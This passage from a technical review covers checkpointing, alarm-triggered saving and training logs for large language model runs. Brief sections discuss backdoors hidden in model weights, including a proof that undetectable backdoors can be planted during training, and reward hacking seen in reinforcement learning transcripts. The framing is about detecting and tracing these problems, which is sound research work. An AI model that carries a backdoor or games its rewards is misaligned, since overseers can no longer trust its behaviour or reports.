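| 40 billion tokens, full schedule | 49.38% | 17.96% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run | 49.06% | 9.38% |

On the language tasks, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. The maths gap was much larger, but those scores seem noisy, since the checkpoint with twice as much training did worse. Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use mid-run checkpoints as substitutes for models fully trained on less data. This doesn't make the checkpoints misleading about their own run, but if a score rises late in training, researchers need to consider whether the falling learning rate or the extra data caused the improvement.

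### Saving more after an alarm

Triggered saving aims to keep dense checkpoints around a change without storing them for the whole run. The training job saves a copy every $d$ steps into a rolling buffer that holds the latest $m$ copies, with each new copy replacing the oldest. The job also computes an indicator during training and applies an alarm rule to it. When the alarm goes off, the job moves the buffer to permanent storage and keeps saving densely for a set number of steps before returning to its normal schedule.

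The buffer lets the team recover states from before the alarm. If the alarm comes $L$ steps after the change began, the buffer is certain to contain a copy from before the change only if

$$(m-1)\,d \ge L$$

With copies every 50 steps and a delay of 400 steps, the buffer needs nine copies. For Beam, nine weights-only copies would take 9 TB, or about 1.5 GB per GPU if the job spread them across the machines' ordinary memory. But a crash could erase copies held only in memory, and crashes are likely around the kind of instability that some alarms detect. Writing the copies to local disk would reduce that risk.

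False alarms can cancel out the storage savings. Beam's pretraining had about 473,000 steps, so an alarm with a 0.1% chance of going off by mistake at each step would do so about 473 times. If the job kept ten weights-only copies for each one, the copies would take up 4.7 PB, two and a half times as much as weights-only copies from all of Beam's regular saves. Limiting the run to 20 false alarms would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.004% per step for all the indicators combined.

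### A method from simulation science

*Partitioning a Large Simulation as It Runs* (Myers, Lawrence and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2014) presents a method for saving the most informative time steps of simulations too large to store in full. The method had to choose steps during the run, without slowing the simulation down or seeing future steps.

The program tracks one number, such as the pressure at a point, and approximates its history with straight lines. It keeps only the latest few time steps in a buffer. For the current segment, which ends where the buffer begins, it stores the number of steps and five running sums, of $t$, $t^2$, $y$, $y^2$ and $ty$, where $t$ is time and $y$ is the value. These are enough to calculate how well a straight line fits the segment, so the work per step stays constant however long the simulation runs.

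At each step the program compares two descriptions of the segment and buffer together: a single line through both, or a separate line for each. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of squared errors for one line and two lines, and $n$ the number of time steps involved. The test statistic is

$$F=\frac{(R_1-R_2)/2}{(R_2+\delta^2 n)/(n-4)}$$

If $F$ is large enough, the program records a breakpoint between the segment and the buffer, where it can save the simulation's state, and then starts a new segment. Otherwise, it adds the oldest buffered step to the segment and continues.

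The constant $\delta^2$ stops the program from reacting to tiny changes. Suppose the values are 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, with the last three in the buffer. Two lines fit perfectly, so $R_2=0$, while $R_1$ is about 3.09. Without $\delta^2$, $F$ would be infinite both for this jump and for a jump from 0 to 0.03. With $\delta^2=0.01$, $F$ is about 51 for the large jump and 0.005 for the small one.

Myers and colleagues tested the method on a 2,000-step simulation of a rocket hitting the Moon. They drew straight lines between 25 evenly spaced time steps and got a total squared error of 1,140. With 25 segments chosen by the method, the error was about a thousand times smaller. Five segments chosen by the method gave roughly the same error as the 25 evenly spaced steps.

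Myers and colleagues picked the settings for these comparisons by hand after trying many combinations, and the results were sensitive to them. In one case the program placed the last breakpoint a few steps too early, which accounted for nearly half of the total error. They recommend tuning the settings on a few runs of the simulation. A team can't repeat a large pretraining run just to tune settings, so it would have to tune on smaller models and hope that the same settings work for the large one.

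The simulation was also an easier case than training. Its pressure values had almost no random noise, while the loss and gradient norm vary from batch to batch. The method also chose breakpoints in the same quantity that the scientists wanted to reconstruct. Triggered saving in a training run instead uses an easily computed signal, such as the gradient norm, to detect changes in something else, such as an internal mechanism.

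### Signals that precede a training fault

For some training faults, an internal signal changes before the loss does. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately introduced rounding errors into the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. These errors affected the gradients.

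Such errors tend to push the weights in the same few directions at every step. A consistent push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors grow only with its square root. After 10,000 steps, a consistent push is 10,000 times its original size, but random errors are only about 100 times theirs. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps and measured how evenly it was spread over different directions:

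$$S=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change in direction $i$. With two directions, $S$ is 2 if their shares are equal and about 1.4 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

In the run with the most severe fault, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. At step 15,000, $S$ was already 13% below its value in a healthy run, and a related measure that depends only on the total strength and the strongest direction was 49% below. The loss and gradient norm were still falling, and test accuracy was still improving. The update norm, which measures the size of the weight change, was 104% of its healthy value, so a team that logged only this norm would probably have missed the fault.

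An alarm that comes 4,000 steps earlier allows a much smaller buffer. With copies every 250 steps, an alarm based on the loss would have needed at least 17 copies to reach back to step 15,000. An alarm based on $S$ could have worked with fewer. However, no buffer would have contained a state from before the fault, because the fault was present from the start of the run. The measurement also needs a copy of the weights from 500 steps earlier, which a rolling buffer can supply.

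Turning this into an alarm would be harder. Huang and colleagues identified the early departure by comparing the faulty run with a healthy one, which a team training a large model for the first time wouldn't have. They did not set an alarm threshold or measure a false-alarm rate. A threshold might also leave little margin between severe and mild faults. A more sensitive measure, based on how the weight changes affect attention scores, dropped about 13% at step 15,000 under the most severe fault. It dropped 9.9% by step 35,000 under the mildest fault, for which they report no upturn in the loss.

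The second indicator was the entropy of the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that assigns tokens to experts. Entropy is low when the router strongly favours one expert for each token. It fell early in several runs with high learning rates or small batches. In some of these runs it later recovered without intervention, so an alarm on the first drop would have been a false alarm. An absolute threshold would not work across models either, because average entropy in finished open models ranged from 49 to 94% of its maximum.

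### Alarms that trigger a cheap response

The gradient norm takes less compute to measure, and Kong, Jia and colleagues (2026) used it in *GNMR* to control training directly. They trained models with some values stored at very low precision, which saves memory but can make training unstable. For each part of the network, their program divides the current gradient norm by its average over all earlier steps. To catch sudden increases, it then divides this ratio by the ratio's own average over the last few steps. If either ratio passes its threshold, the program temporarily switches that part to higher precision.

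A 1.3-billion-parameter model failed to converge with 4-bit storage, but with occasional switches to 8 bits it reached a perplexity of 15.71, close to the 15.56 reached with 16-bit storage. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) This suggests that the alarms often identified parts of the network that needed higher precision. It doesn't show how long before a visible problem the alarms came, since Kong and colleagues designed the program to respond to trouble as it arises.

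In models with 60 and 350 million parameters, each ratio exceeded its threshold in 0.016 to 0.141% of cases, depending on the settings. Some of these alarms were presumably justified, so these are not false-alarm rates. The rates apply to each part of the network separately, so with 200 parts and a rate of 0.1%, an alarm would go off somewhere every five steps on average. That is acceptable if the response is to increase precision briefly, but far too frequent if each alarm makes the job save several checkpoints.

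The historical average is also unreliable early in training, when there are few earlier steps to average, so Kong and colleagues used a higher threshold for the first 2.5% of steps in some runs. In Pythia and OLMo 3, the readout and the first persona vectors changed or emerged within roughly the first 1% of training. An alarm with a higher early threshold would therefore be least sensitive when extra checkpoints are most useful for a developmental study.

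### Evidence for developmental changes

Both of these studies concern faults. It is less clear whether signals that take little compute to measure also reveal ordinary development. The strongest positive example is still the bump in the loss that Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed. A second, more tentative example comes from He and colleagues, who found that the main directions of Pythia's readout moved most between steps 128 and 512, just before the period in which the model's features reorganised. This measurement requires only the weights, so a training job could make it during the run, but they calculated it afterwards from widely spaced checkpoints and didn't test it as an alarm.

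Other changes did not obviously show up in the loss. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the movement of Pythia's attention and feed-forward weights changed at different times, and that these changes did not all correspond to one event in the loss curve. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information OLMo 2's activations contained about its input text. The amount grew, then shrank as the model discarded details that did not help it predict. The second phase began as the loss levelled off, when there was little sudden movement in the loss to trigger an alarm.

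Alarms based on a model's answers can also come late. He et al. tested whether Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a simple classifier could identify with nearly perfect accuracy whether the subject was singular or plural from the hidden states. The model's choice of verb was still at chance because its readout did not yet use that information. An alarm on the model's accuracy would have gone off only after the internal change was well advanced, when a short buffer might no longer have held the earlier states.

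The evidence that online signals can give early warning is therefore good for particular faults but only scattered for developmental changes. None of these studies ran an alarm during pretraining and counted how many known developmental changes it detected. Researchers could run such a test with fairly few resources by training a small model, saving it at every step, and checking which alarms would have gone off before induction heads formed.

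### What a missed alarm costs

If a job saves checkpoints only after alarms, a missed alarm can leave no checkpoint near the change. If it also saves a baseline checkpoint every $D$ steps, the team still has one state from before a lasting change and one from after it, at most $D$ steps apart. The team can then restart training from the earlier checkpoint and save more between the two.

The baseline helps much less with temporary changes. If alarms catch a share $s$ of them and baseline checkpoints catch the rest with probability $w/D$, the overall chance is

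$$s+(1-s)\frac{w}{D}$$

If changes last 50 steps, checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, and alarms catch 30% of changes, the checkpoints and alarms together catch 33.5%. Saving a checkpoint every 250 steps raises the total to 44% but takes four times the storage. Updating an indicator's running maximum at every step would take less storage and still show that such a change had happened, provided the team had chosen an indicator that responds to it.

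Regular checkpoints also prevent a bias in the evidence. Suppose a team saves extra checkpoints only when the loss jumps, and later finds that new mechanisms usually appear near those jumps. The saving rule could have produced that pattern, because the team has few checkpoints from the periods between jumps. Checkpoints saved on a fixed schedule allow a comparison with those periods, and only they can show how often a mechanism formed without triggering an extra save.

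## Which indicators can be recovered after training

Checkpoints on a fixed schedule let researchers compute many indicators long after a run has ended. Other indicators are lost however often the team saved. An indicator is recoverable if researchers can still compute it from what the team kept, so the answer depends on the inputs to the calculation. For an indicator at a single step $t$, these can include

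$$I_t=f(\theta_t,\ s_t,\ b_t,\ r_t,\ e_t,\ d)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weights, $s_t$ the optimizer state, $b_t$ the training batch, $r_t$ the random-number state, $e_t$ anything that happened outside the training program, and $d$ reference data, such as fixed test texts. Most indicators need only a few of these.

### What the team needs to save

| What the team must have saved | Example indicator | Where it is |
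|---|---|---|
| Weights | Distance between two checkpoints | Any two checkpoints |
| Weights and reference data | In-context learning score on fixed texts | Any checkpoint, plus the texts, tokenizer and model code |
| Optimizer state | Typical size of each weight's recent gradients | Full checkpoints |
| Weights, exact batch and random state | Gradient of one training example at a given step | A full checkpoint from that step, plus the training data in its original order |
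| Weights at every step | Total distance that the weights travelled | Only a checkpoint from every step |
| A record of outside events | Reward for a task that used a live web search | Logs from the time |

A full checkpoint stores the data position rather than the training batch itself, so a team can recover the batch only if it also keeps the training text in its original order. At 4 bytes per token, Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens would take up about 95 TB, as much as 12 full checkpoints. The team may also have to delete some of the text later, for example for legal reasons, and it then can't rebuild the batches that contained that text.

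The optimizer state preserves some of the recent past. Adding up Adam's average squared gradients over all the weights gives, once training is well under way,

$$\sum_j v_{t,j}\approx(1-\beta_2)\sum_{k\ge 0}\beta_2^{\,k}\,\lVert g_{t-k}\rVert^2$$

which is a running average of the squared gradient norm. With $\beta_2=0.95$, a common setting for large language models, the latest 20 steps make up 64% of this average. A single full checkpoint therefore contains a smoothed gradient norm even if nobody logged one.

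Frequent checkpoints are not enough to recover indicators that accumulate over the run. If a weight goes from 1 to 3 and back to 2 between two saves, it has moved a total of 3, but the checkpoints show a change of only 1.

### Six hard cases

In the table below, "recoverable" allows for small rounding differences, because different hardware may add numbers in different orders. The last column assumes the team doesn't rerun the missing steps from an earlier checkpoint.

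| Indicator | At a saved step | Between saved steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm before clipping | Recoverable with the batch | Lost |
| Loss on an example at first exposure | Recoverable | Approximable |
| Largest attention logit | Recoverable with the batch | Lost |
| Expert routing loads | Recoverable with the batch, almost exactly | Approximable, except for brief spikes |
| Summed influence of one example | Recoverable for that step's share | Approximable |
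| Scores on a fixed probe set | Fully recoverable | Approximable if they change smoothly |

Clipping is a cap that training programs usually apply to the gradient before the optimizer uses it. If the gradient norm exceeds a limit $c$, the program shrinks the whole gradient:

$$g'=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8). Adam's averages contain only the clipped values, so the smoothed norm in a full checkpoint can never exceed the limit. Full checkpoints from two consecutive steps are enough to work out the gradient that Adam used, but its norm would be 1 in both cases. Researchers can recover the original norm at a saved step by running the next batch through the model again. Beam's pretraining saved a checkpoint only every 250 steps, so they would need a log for the other 249. A log of every step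 would take up 1.9 MB at 4 bytes per step.

A model's loss on a training text at first exposure shows how well it predicts that text before learning from it. Later checkpoints have already trained on the text, so their loss may be lower because the model has memorized it. The last checkpoint before the exposure is a better substitute. For Beam, this checkpoint would be at most 250 steps old, and the error would be whatever the model learned in those steps, which is a lot near the start of training and very little near the end. Researchers need a record of when the text appeared to choose the right checkpoint, and an earlier copy of the text in the training data would spoil the measurement. The exact loss is available during training, because the training program computes a loss for every token before averaging. Saving one 4-byte loss for each of Beam's 1.45 billion pretraining sequences would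 take 5.8 GB, and saving one 2-byte loss per token would take 48 TB, or about six full checkpoints.

An attention logit is the score that an attention head gives to a token before it converts the scores into shares of attention. Teams watch the largest logit because very large ones can make training unstable. With ordinary attention, one head computes about 134 million logits for a sequence of 16,384 tokens, or about 100 trillion for the 768,000 sequences between two Beam checkpoints. The largest may occur in only one text at one step. Rerunning the batches from saved steps therefore gives only a lower limit for the maximum, and a spike between two saves can't be measured afterward. Fast attention software doesn't write out all the logits, but it tracks a running maximum for each token to prevent overflow, so exporting the overall maximum during training requires code changes but little extra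 arithmetic.

Expert routing loads, the numbers of tokens that a router sends to each expert, are easier to estimate if they change gradually. Rerunning the original batch at a saved step gives nearly the original loads, though a few tokens may go to different experts because a tiny rounding difference can change the choice between two experts with almost equal scores. Verma describes a case in which storing the weights at lower precision changed the choice of experts partway through a model's attempt at a task, so heavily rounded checkpoints are poorly suited to measuring routing. Some software also limits how many tokens each expert accepts and drops the rest. Which tokens it drops can depend on how it split the batch across GPUs, so the team would have to save a record of that split too.

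The summed influence of one example adds up how much it lowered the loss on a chosen validation text each time the model trained on it. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, this is

$$\phi_z=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_z^{(t)}$$

where the contribution $\phi_z^{(t)}$ is zero at any step whose batch doesn't include example $z$. An exact sum requires the weights at every step that used the example, which is why their program computes it during training. If each text appears only once, the sum has a single term, and researchers can estimate it from the gradients at the nearest checkpoint. They can also choose the validation text after the run, which the online method doesn't allow. The online scores contain some error as well. On GPT-2, the simpler formula for the effect of one step was generally within 10% of the true value, and the more detailed formula was within 4%.

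Retraining the model with and without the example would not recover the lost value because, as Wang and colleagues point out, retraining methods measure an example's average effect over many possible runs, not its effect in one particular run. The combined influence of all examples is much easier to recover. The examples' contributions between two checkpoints add up to the change in validation loss, which researchers can measure by evaluating both checkpoints. For Beam, though, that change would combine the effects of 768,000 sequences.

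Researchers can fully recover scores on a fixed probe set for training steps with saved checkpoints, and they can improve the measurement later. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. If Verma had kept the scores but deleted the models, nobody could have run the larger test.

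### Reinforcement learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning, much of the training data consists of the model's own graded attempts at tasks. Engineers call each complete attempt a rollout, and they call the model being trained the policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, or around 41 rollouts per second.

Beam's reinforcement learning was fully asynchronous, so the system kept generating new rollouts while it trained on finished ones. In such a system, a rollout often comes from a slightly older policy than the one that learns from it. If the software updates the weights during a long rollout, the beginning and end may come from different versions of the policy. Reflection saved a checkpoint every two steps, so it may not have saved the exact weights that produced a particular rollout.

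Even the right weights would not be enough to recreate the rollout. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and small rounding differences can change the pick even with the same random numbers. If this happens to one token in 10,000, a rollout of 20,000 tokens has a 14% chance of coming out the same. After the first changed token, the rest of the text can differ too.

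The environment may also have changed. Beam's tasks included web searches and terminal commands. A search may return different pages a month later, and a program that finished just within its time limit may fail on a busier machine. Transcripts and rewards therefore cannot be reliably reproduced later, so the team has to save them during training.

Researchers can still measure the policy's average behaviour from saved checkpoints. Reflection reports that Beam's capabilities kept improving as it used more compute for reinforcement learning, and Reflection could check this again by testing the checkpoints on the same tasks. New rollouts give a good estimate of how often the policy succeeds, but they are a poor way to find rare behaviour. Something that happens once in a million rollouts would appear about 100 times in a run of Beam's size, but a later test of 10,000 rollouts would have only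 a 1% chance of showing it. If the rare behaviour is a trick that earns an undeserved reward, training may make it more common, and the first few transcripts that contain it are the only direct evidence of how it began.

Transcripts take up little space compared with checkpoints. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, so each token fits in 3 bytes. If its rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens, 100 million transcripts would take up 6 TB, less than half the size of one 14.5 TB checkpoint from the same stage. Rewards and policy version numbers would add less than 1 GB.

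It is also worth saving the probability that the policy gave to each token when it generated the text. Asynchronous systems often use it to correct for the age of a rollout:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ when the model generated it, and $\pi_{\text{train}}(y)$ is its probability under the policy being trained. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The generating software and the training software can compute different probabilities for the same token, as happened in Verma, so recalculating the generation probabilities later may not give the values that the model sampled from. Saving them during generation, at 4 bytes per token, would raise the total for Beam to 14 TB.

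The record also needs to include rollouts that were not used for training. Some algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, and they discard the task if every attempt earned the same reward. Suppose the model always fails half of the tasks and succeeds at the other half 50% of the time. Its true success rate is 25%, but the rate calculated from only the rollouts used for training would be about 50%.

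Machine failures can also bias the saved transcripts toward short attempts. If a machine stores a transcript only when the attempt ends, a failure erases the transcripts of unfinished attempts. A two-hour attempt is about 12 times as likely to be interrupted by a failure as a ten-minute one. Saving each part of the transcript as the model produces it avoids most of this loss.

Rewards alone can also mislead. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If the transcripts were saved, researchers can regrade the attempts with a better rule. This corrects the measurements, but the model has already learned from the wrong rewards.

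### What a log of indicators leaves out

Very different models can have the same loss and gradient norm, so a log of these numbers is not enough to determine, for example, whether a particular attention head had become an induction head. That requires the weights or another record of the relevant information.

Errors in a log can also be permanent. Suppose one GPU processes 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another processes 300 tokens with an average loss of 1. The true average over all 400 tokens is 1.25, but a program that averages the two GPUs' averages will log 1.5. If the log contains only that number, nobody can correct it later, because the true average depends on how many tokens each GPU processed. If each GPU also logs its total loss and token count (200 and 100 for the first, 300 and 300 for the second), the true average can be recovered by dividing the combined loss by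 the combined token count.

For more complicated indicators too, logging the parts of a calculation usually takes only slightly more space than logging the result, and it lets researchers combine the parts differently later. Logging the version number of the measurement code also helps, because a bug fix halfway through a run can look like a change in the model.

Researchers can check the log by recomputing an indicator from the saved weights at each checkpoint and comparing it with the value logged at the same step. If the two values always differ by the same factor, researchers can probably use that factor to correct the values logged between checkpoints. An irregular error is harder to correct. This check works for scores on fixed texts, but an indicator computed on the training batch can be checked only if the team kept that batch.

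After a crash, a training job returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed, so the log may contain two values for the same step. Only the second comes from the steps that led to the final model. Beam's pretraining had 103 recoveries, with an average loss of about 125 steps each, so it would have repeated roughly 13,000 steps. Unless the log records which restart each value belongs to, researchers may match a checkpoint with values from discarded steps.

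### Defects that form during training

Some interpretability researchers argue that a final model may contain defects that were visible only while they were forming. A backdoor, for example, might be spread across the weights in a form nobody can recognise. During training, however, particular examples pushed particular weights towards it. A record of those changes could show where the backdoor came from and perhaps reveal that it exists.

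Researchers have recorded how each training example changed the weights of small language models. They used these gradients to link some neurons to words that the neurons helped to predict, which a simple comparison of activations had failed to do. They confirmed the links by switching off the neurons in the trained model. That test supports the method, but it also shows that the final weights still contained the information that the gradients had helped the researchers find.

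Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple networks and under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with access to the weights and the training data. In their construction, the tampering is in the random numbers that set up the network and the training that follows is ordinary, so a record of gradients would not expose the backdoor either.

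Storing a complete record is infeasible for large models, since the separate gradients for a single Beam batch would take up 3.1 PB. Compressed sketches like Nautiyal's are far smaller, but the evidence that they preserve useful information comes from small models and fine-tuning.

Researchers have a stronger record of answering unforeseen questions with saved weights. EleutherAI released Pythia's checkpoints in 2023, and three years later He and colleagues used them to study when categories of meaning appeared in the readout. Ji and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints to test indicators of how the loss surface changes, and found problems with the standard one. Neither group needed its measurements to be part of the original training run.

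Researchers who save the data order with the weights can answer some of the questions that motivate gradient records. For example, if they discover a backdoor and its trigger a year after training, they can test the trigger on each checkpoint to find the 250-step interval in which it first worked. For Beam, they would then have to search 768,000 sequences for a likely cause instead of all 1.45 billion, although earlier examples might also have contributed. This approach fails if nobody finds the trigger. A gradient record might then help, but only if researchers could distinguish a suspicious pattern from the billions of ordinary ones.

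### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

A record of past models gained a new use in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models after pretraining but before later stages) back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity (average loss per token) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics.

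METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, soon reused the figures to measure how fast loss was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how two straight lines were fitted to the results for the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR could do this without access to the models because the numbers it needed were published.

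OpenAI doesn't state whether it logged each value during the original training run or measured the old models later. The GPT-3.5 figure is for OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests a later measurement on stored weights. But Pachocki also calls it the main dataset that the company has been tracking, so some of the values may come from the original runs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the dataset as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not trained on. If OpenAI took the snapshot after GPT-3.5 finished training, it must have measured that model later.

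Microsoft showed that such a measurement requires little beyond a model and the test set. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft as saying that the result is directly comparable to OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer.

Comparisons between older and newer OpenAI models may be less secure. The same post mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Dividing by the number of bytes removes this effect:

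$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{loss per token}\times\text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}$$

For example, if one tokenizer cuts a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 900, a loss of 0.90 nats per token with the first and 1.00 with the second both total 900 nats, or 0.32 bits per byte. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens on OpenAI's code and the company made no correction, the record understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the slow trend before 2026 looks slower than it was.

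OpenAI could fix this without the old models, because the correction needs only the logged losses, the test set and the tokenizers, but METR could not because the test set is private. thezvi also mentions the test set's small size as a reason for doubt. Resolving that doubt would require the old weights and more text that none of the models had trained on. Even then, an old model might do badly on recent code partly because the code uses tools that didn't exist when the model was trained.

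Anthropic followed with its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures that show how much pretraining loss misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On a capabilities index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reanalyzing the loss record could not have revealed these differences, because they appear only when someone tests the finished models.

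## Replaying training from sparse checkpoints

Researchers can recover many of the indicators between checkpoints by rerunning the training between them. They load a full checkpoint, add the measurement they now want, and rerun only the steps they need. Suppose an attention head does not continue repeated patterns at step 10,000 but does at step 10,250. A team can rerun those 250 steps and score the head after each one, even if nobody had thought of the score during the original run.

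In *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this approach hindsight logging. Their tool, Flor, saves checkpoints during training and reruns parts of the program later. In one of their examples, recording histograms of a small image network's weights, gradients and activations four times per pass through the data added 180% to training time. Hindsight logging postpones this extra work and limits it to the parts of training that turn out to matter.

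Replays can also run in parallel, because each checkpoint is a separate starting point. Two checkpoints divide a run into three stretches, which three workers can rerun at the same time without communicating. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Flor's rule for saving

Flor divides a training program into blocks, usually one pass through the training data each, and decides after every block whether to save. Let $M$ be the time to save a checkpoint, $C$ the time to compute a block, $n$ the number of blocks run so far and $k$ the number of checkpoints taken. Flor saves if

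$$\frac{M}{C}<\frac{n}{k+1}\,\min\left(\frac{1}{1+c},\ \epsilon\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the overhead that the user allows and $c$ is the time to restore a checkpoint divided by the time to save it.

The rule sets two limits. The total time spent saving checkpoints, including the one under consideration, must stay below a fraction $\epsilon$ of the computing time. Saving a checkpoint and loading it back must also take less time than computing the blocks between two checkpoints, since otherwise rerunning them would be faster. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, $c$ averaged 1.38, which makes $1/(1+c)$ about 0.42. They set $\epsilon$ to 6.67%, so only the first limit had any effect.

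Suppose a save takes half as long as a block, so $M/C$ is 0.5. With 6.67% overhead allowed, Flor saves when $n/(k+1)$ exceeds about 7.5. The first checkpoints come after blocks 8, 15, 23 and 30, or about one every 7.5 blocks. If a save takes only 1% as long as a block, Flor saves after every block.

The rule accounts for time but not storage. With asynchronous checkpointing like Beam's, a save adds almost nothing to training time, so the rule would allow a checkpoint after every block, and the team would need a separate storage limit.

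### Eight workloads and two kinds of replay

Garcia and colleagues tested Flor on eight training jobs, using machines with four GPUs each. Two jobs fine-tuned a language model, and the others trained models for image classification, language modelling, speech recognition and translation. When Flor saved after every pass through the data, it added 91% and 28% to the running times of the two fine-tuning jobs, which had large checkpoints and short passes. With the saving rule, the added time stayed within the 6.67% limit for every job.

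The speed of a replay depends on where the researcher places the new measurement. Training code usually has an inner loop that processes one batch at a time and an outer loop that repeats it for each pass through the data. If the measurement is in the outer loop, such as a test score after each pass, Flor can load the inner loop's saved result instead of training again. These replays were 7 to 1,123 times as fast as rerunning the whole job. But they are essentially automated offline analysis and can't recover anything from between the checkpoints.

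To add a measurement in the inner loop, such as a histogram of gradients after each batch, Flor has to rerun the training, and only parallel replay can shorten the wait. One image network trained for 200 passes. With 16 GPUs, at least one GPU has to repeat 13 passes, which limits the speedup to 15.4, and Flor came fairly close to this. The two fine-tuning jobs had so few checkpoints that Flor could divide each into only six parts. Four GPUs need two rounds to process six parts, which limits the speedup to 3. Saving checkpoints less often therefore makes later replays slower, because there are fewer parts to run in parallel.

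Flor automatically infers which parts of the program's state a checkpoint must contain, but it can miss some. After a replay, it compares the loss and accuracy with those in the original log and warns the user if they differ.

*Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many versions of a program. Its system, FlorDB, stores the code for every run. An engineer can add a measurement to the newest version, and FlorDB inserts it into older versions and reruns them. Before a replay, FlorDB uses timings from the original runs to predict how long it will take. These predictions were within 5% of the actual time, so an engineer can narrow a long request before starting it. Predictions for a large cluster would also have to allow for slow restarts and any change in hardware.

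### What an exact replay needs

A replay is exact if it produces the same weights as the original run, bit for bit. An exact replay has to train on the same text in the same order. In many data loaders the order depends on the number of GPUs, so a replay on a smaller cluster would use different batches. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a 1.6-billion-parameter language model designed so that outsiders could check any step of its training. Their program arranges all the text into one numbered sequence of windows before dividing it among GPUs. Window 13 goes to GPU 1 in a job with four GPUs and to GPU 5 in a job with eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes another loader that keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

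A replay must also reproduce the original run's random numbers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that different generations of hardware can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so it doesn't depend on the hardware or on how many numbers the program has already drawn.

The team also needs the original software. Reflection froze its code before pretraining but restarted the job with fixes for the last 20% of the steps, so replaying stretches from throughout the run would require at least two versions. The new measurement must also leave the training calculation unchanged. If it uses so much memory that the team has to shrink the microbatches, the program will add up the gradients in a different order and round them differently.

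Even with the right software, a program may restore its state incorrectly. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, tested three training frameworks at Amazon and found five faults in which the resumed state differed from the checkpoint without any error message. In one, the optimizer lost its step count, which Adam uses to enlarge its running averages early in training, when they contain few gradients. With common settings, resetting the count late in a run would make the first update after the reset about 2.2 times as large as it should be. In the faulty run, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Wen and colleagues catch such faults by comparing each GPU's state after loading with its state when saved.

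### The cost of identical arithmetic

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the order in which GPUs add up their results. AMD's guide for GPU users, *Determinism and reproducibility*, therefore treats seeded runs, which add little overhead, as a separate goal from bitwise determinism. Both the original run and the replay have to use deterministic arithmetic, so any slowdown affects all of training.

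The size of the slowdown depends on what the team wants to be able to change between the run and its replay. The table's figures come from *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which collected some from earlier systems and added its own. Megatron Core is NVIDIA's library for large training jobs.

| System | What can change without changing the result | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing, since the replay needs the same hardware and layout | 2% |
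| CertiSum | The division of work across GPUs, and the GPU's manufacturer | 11.8 to 60.5% with larger inputs |
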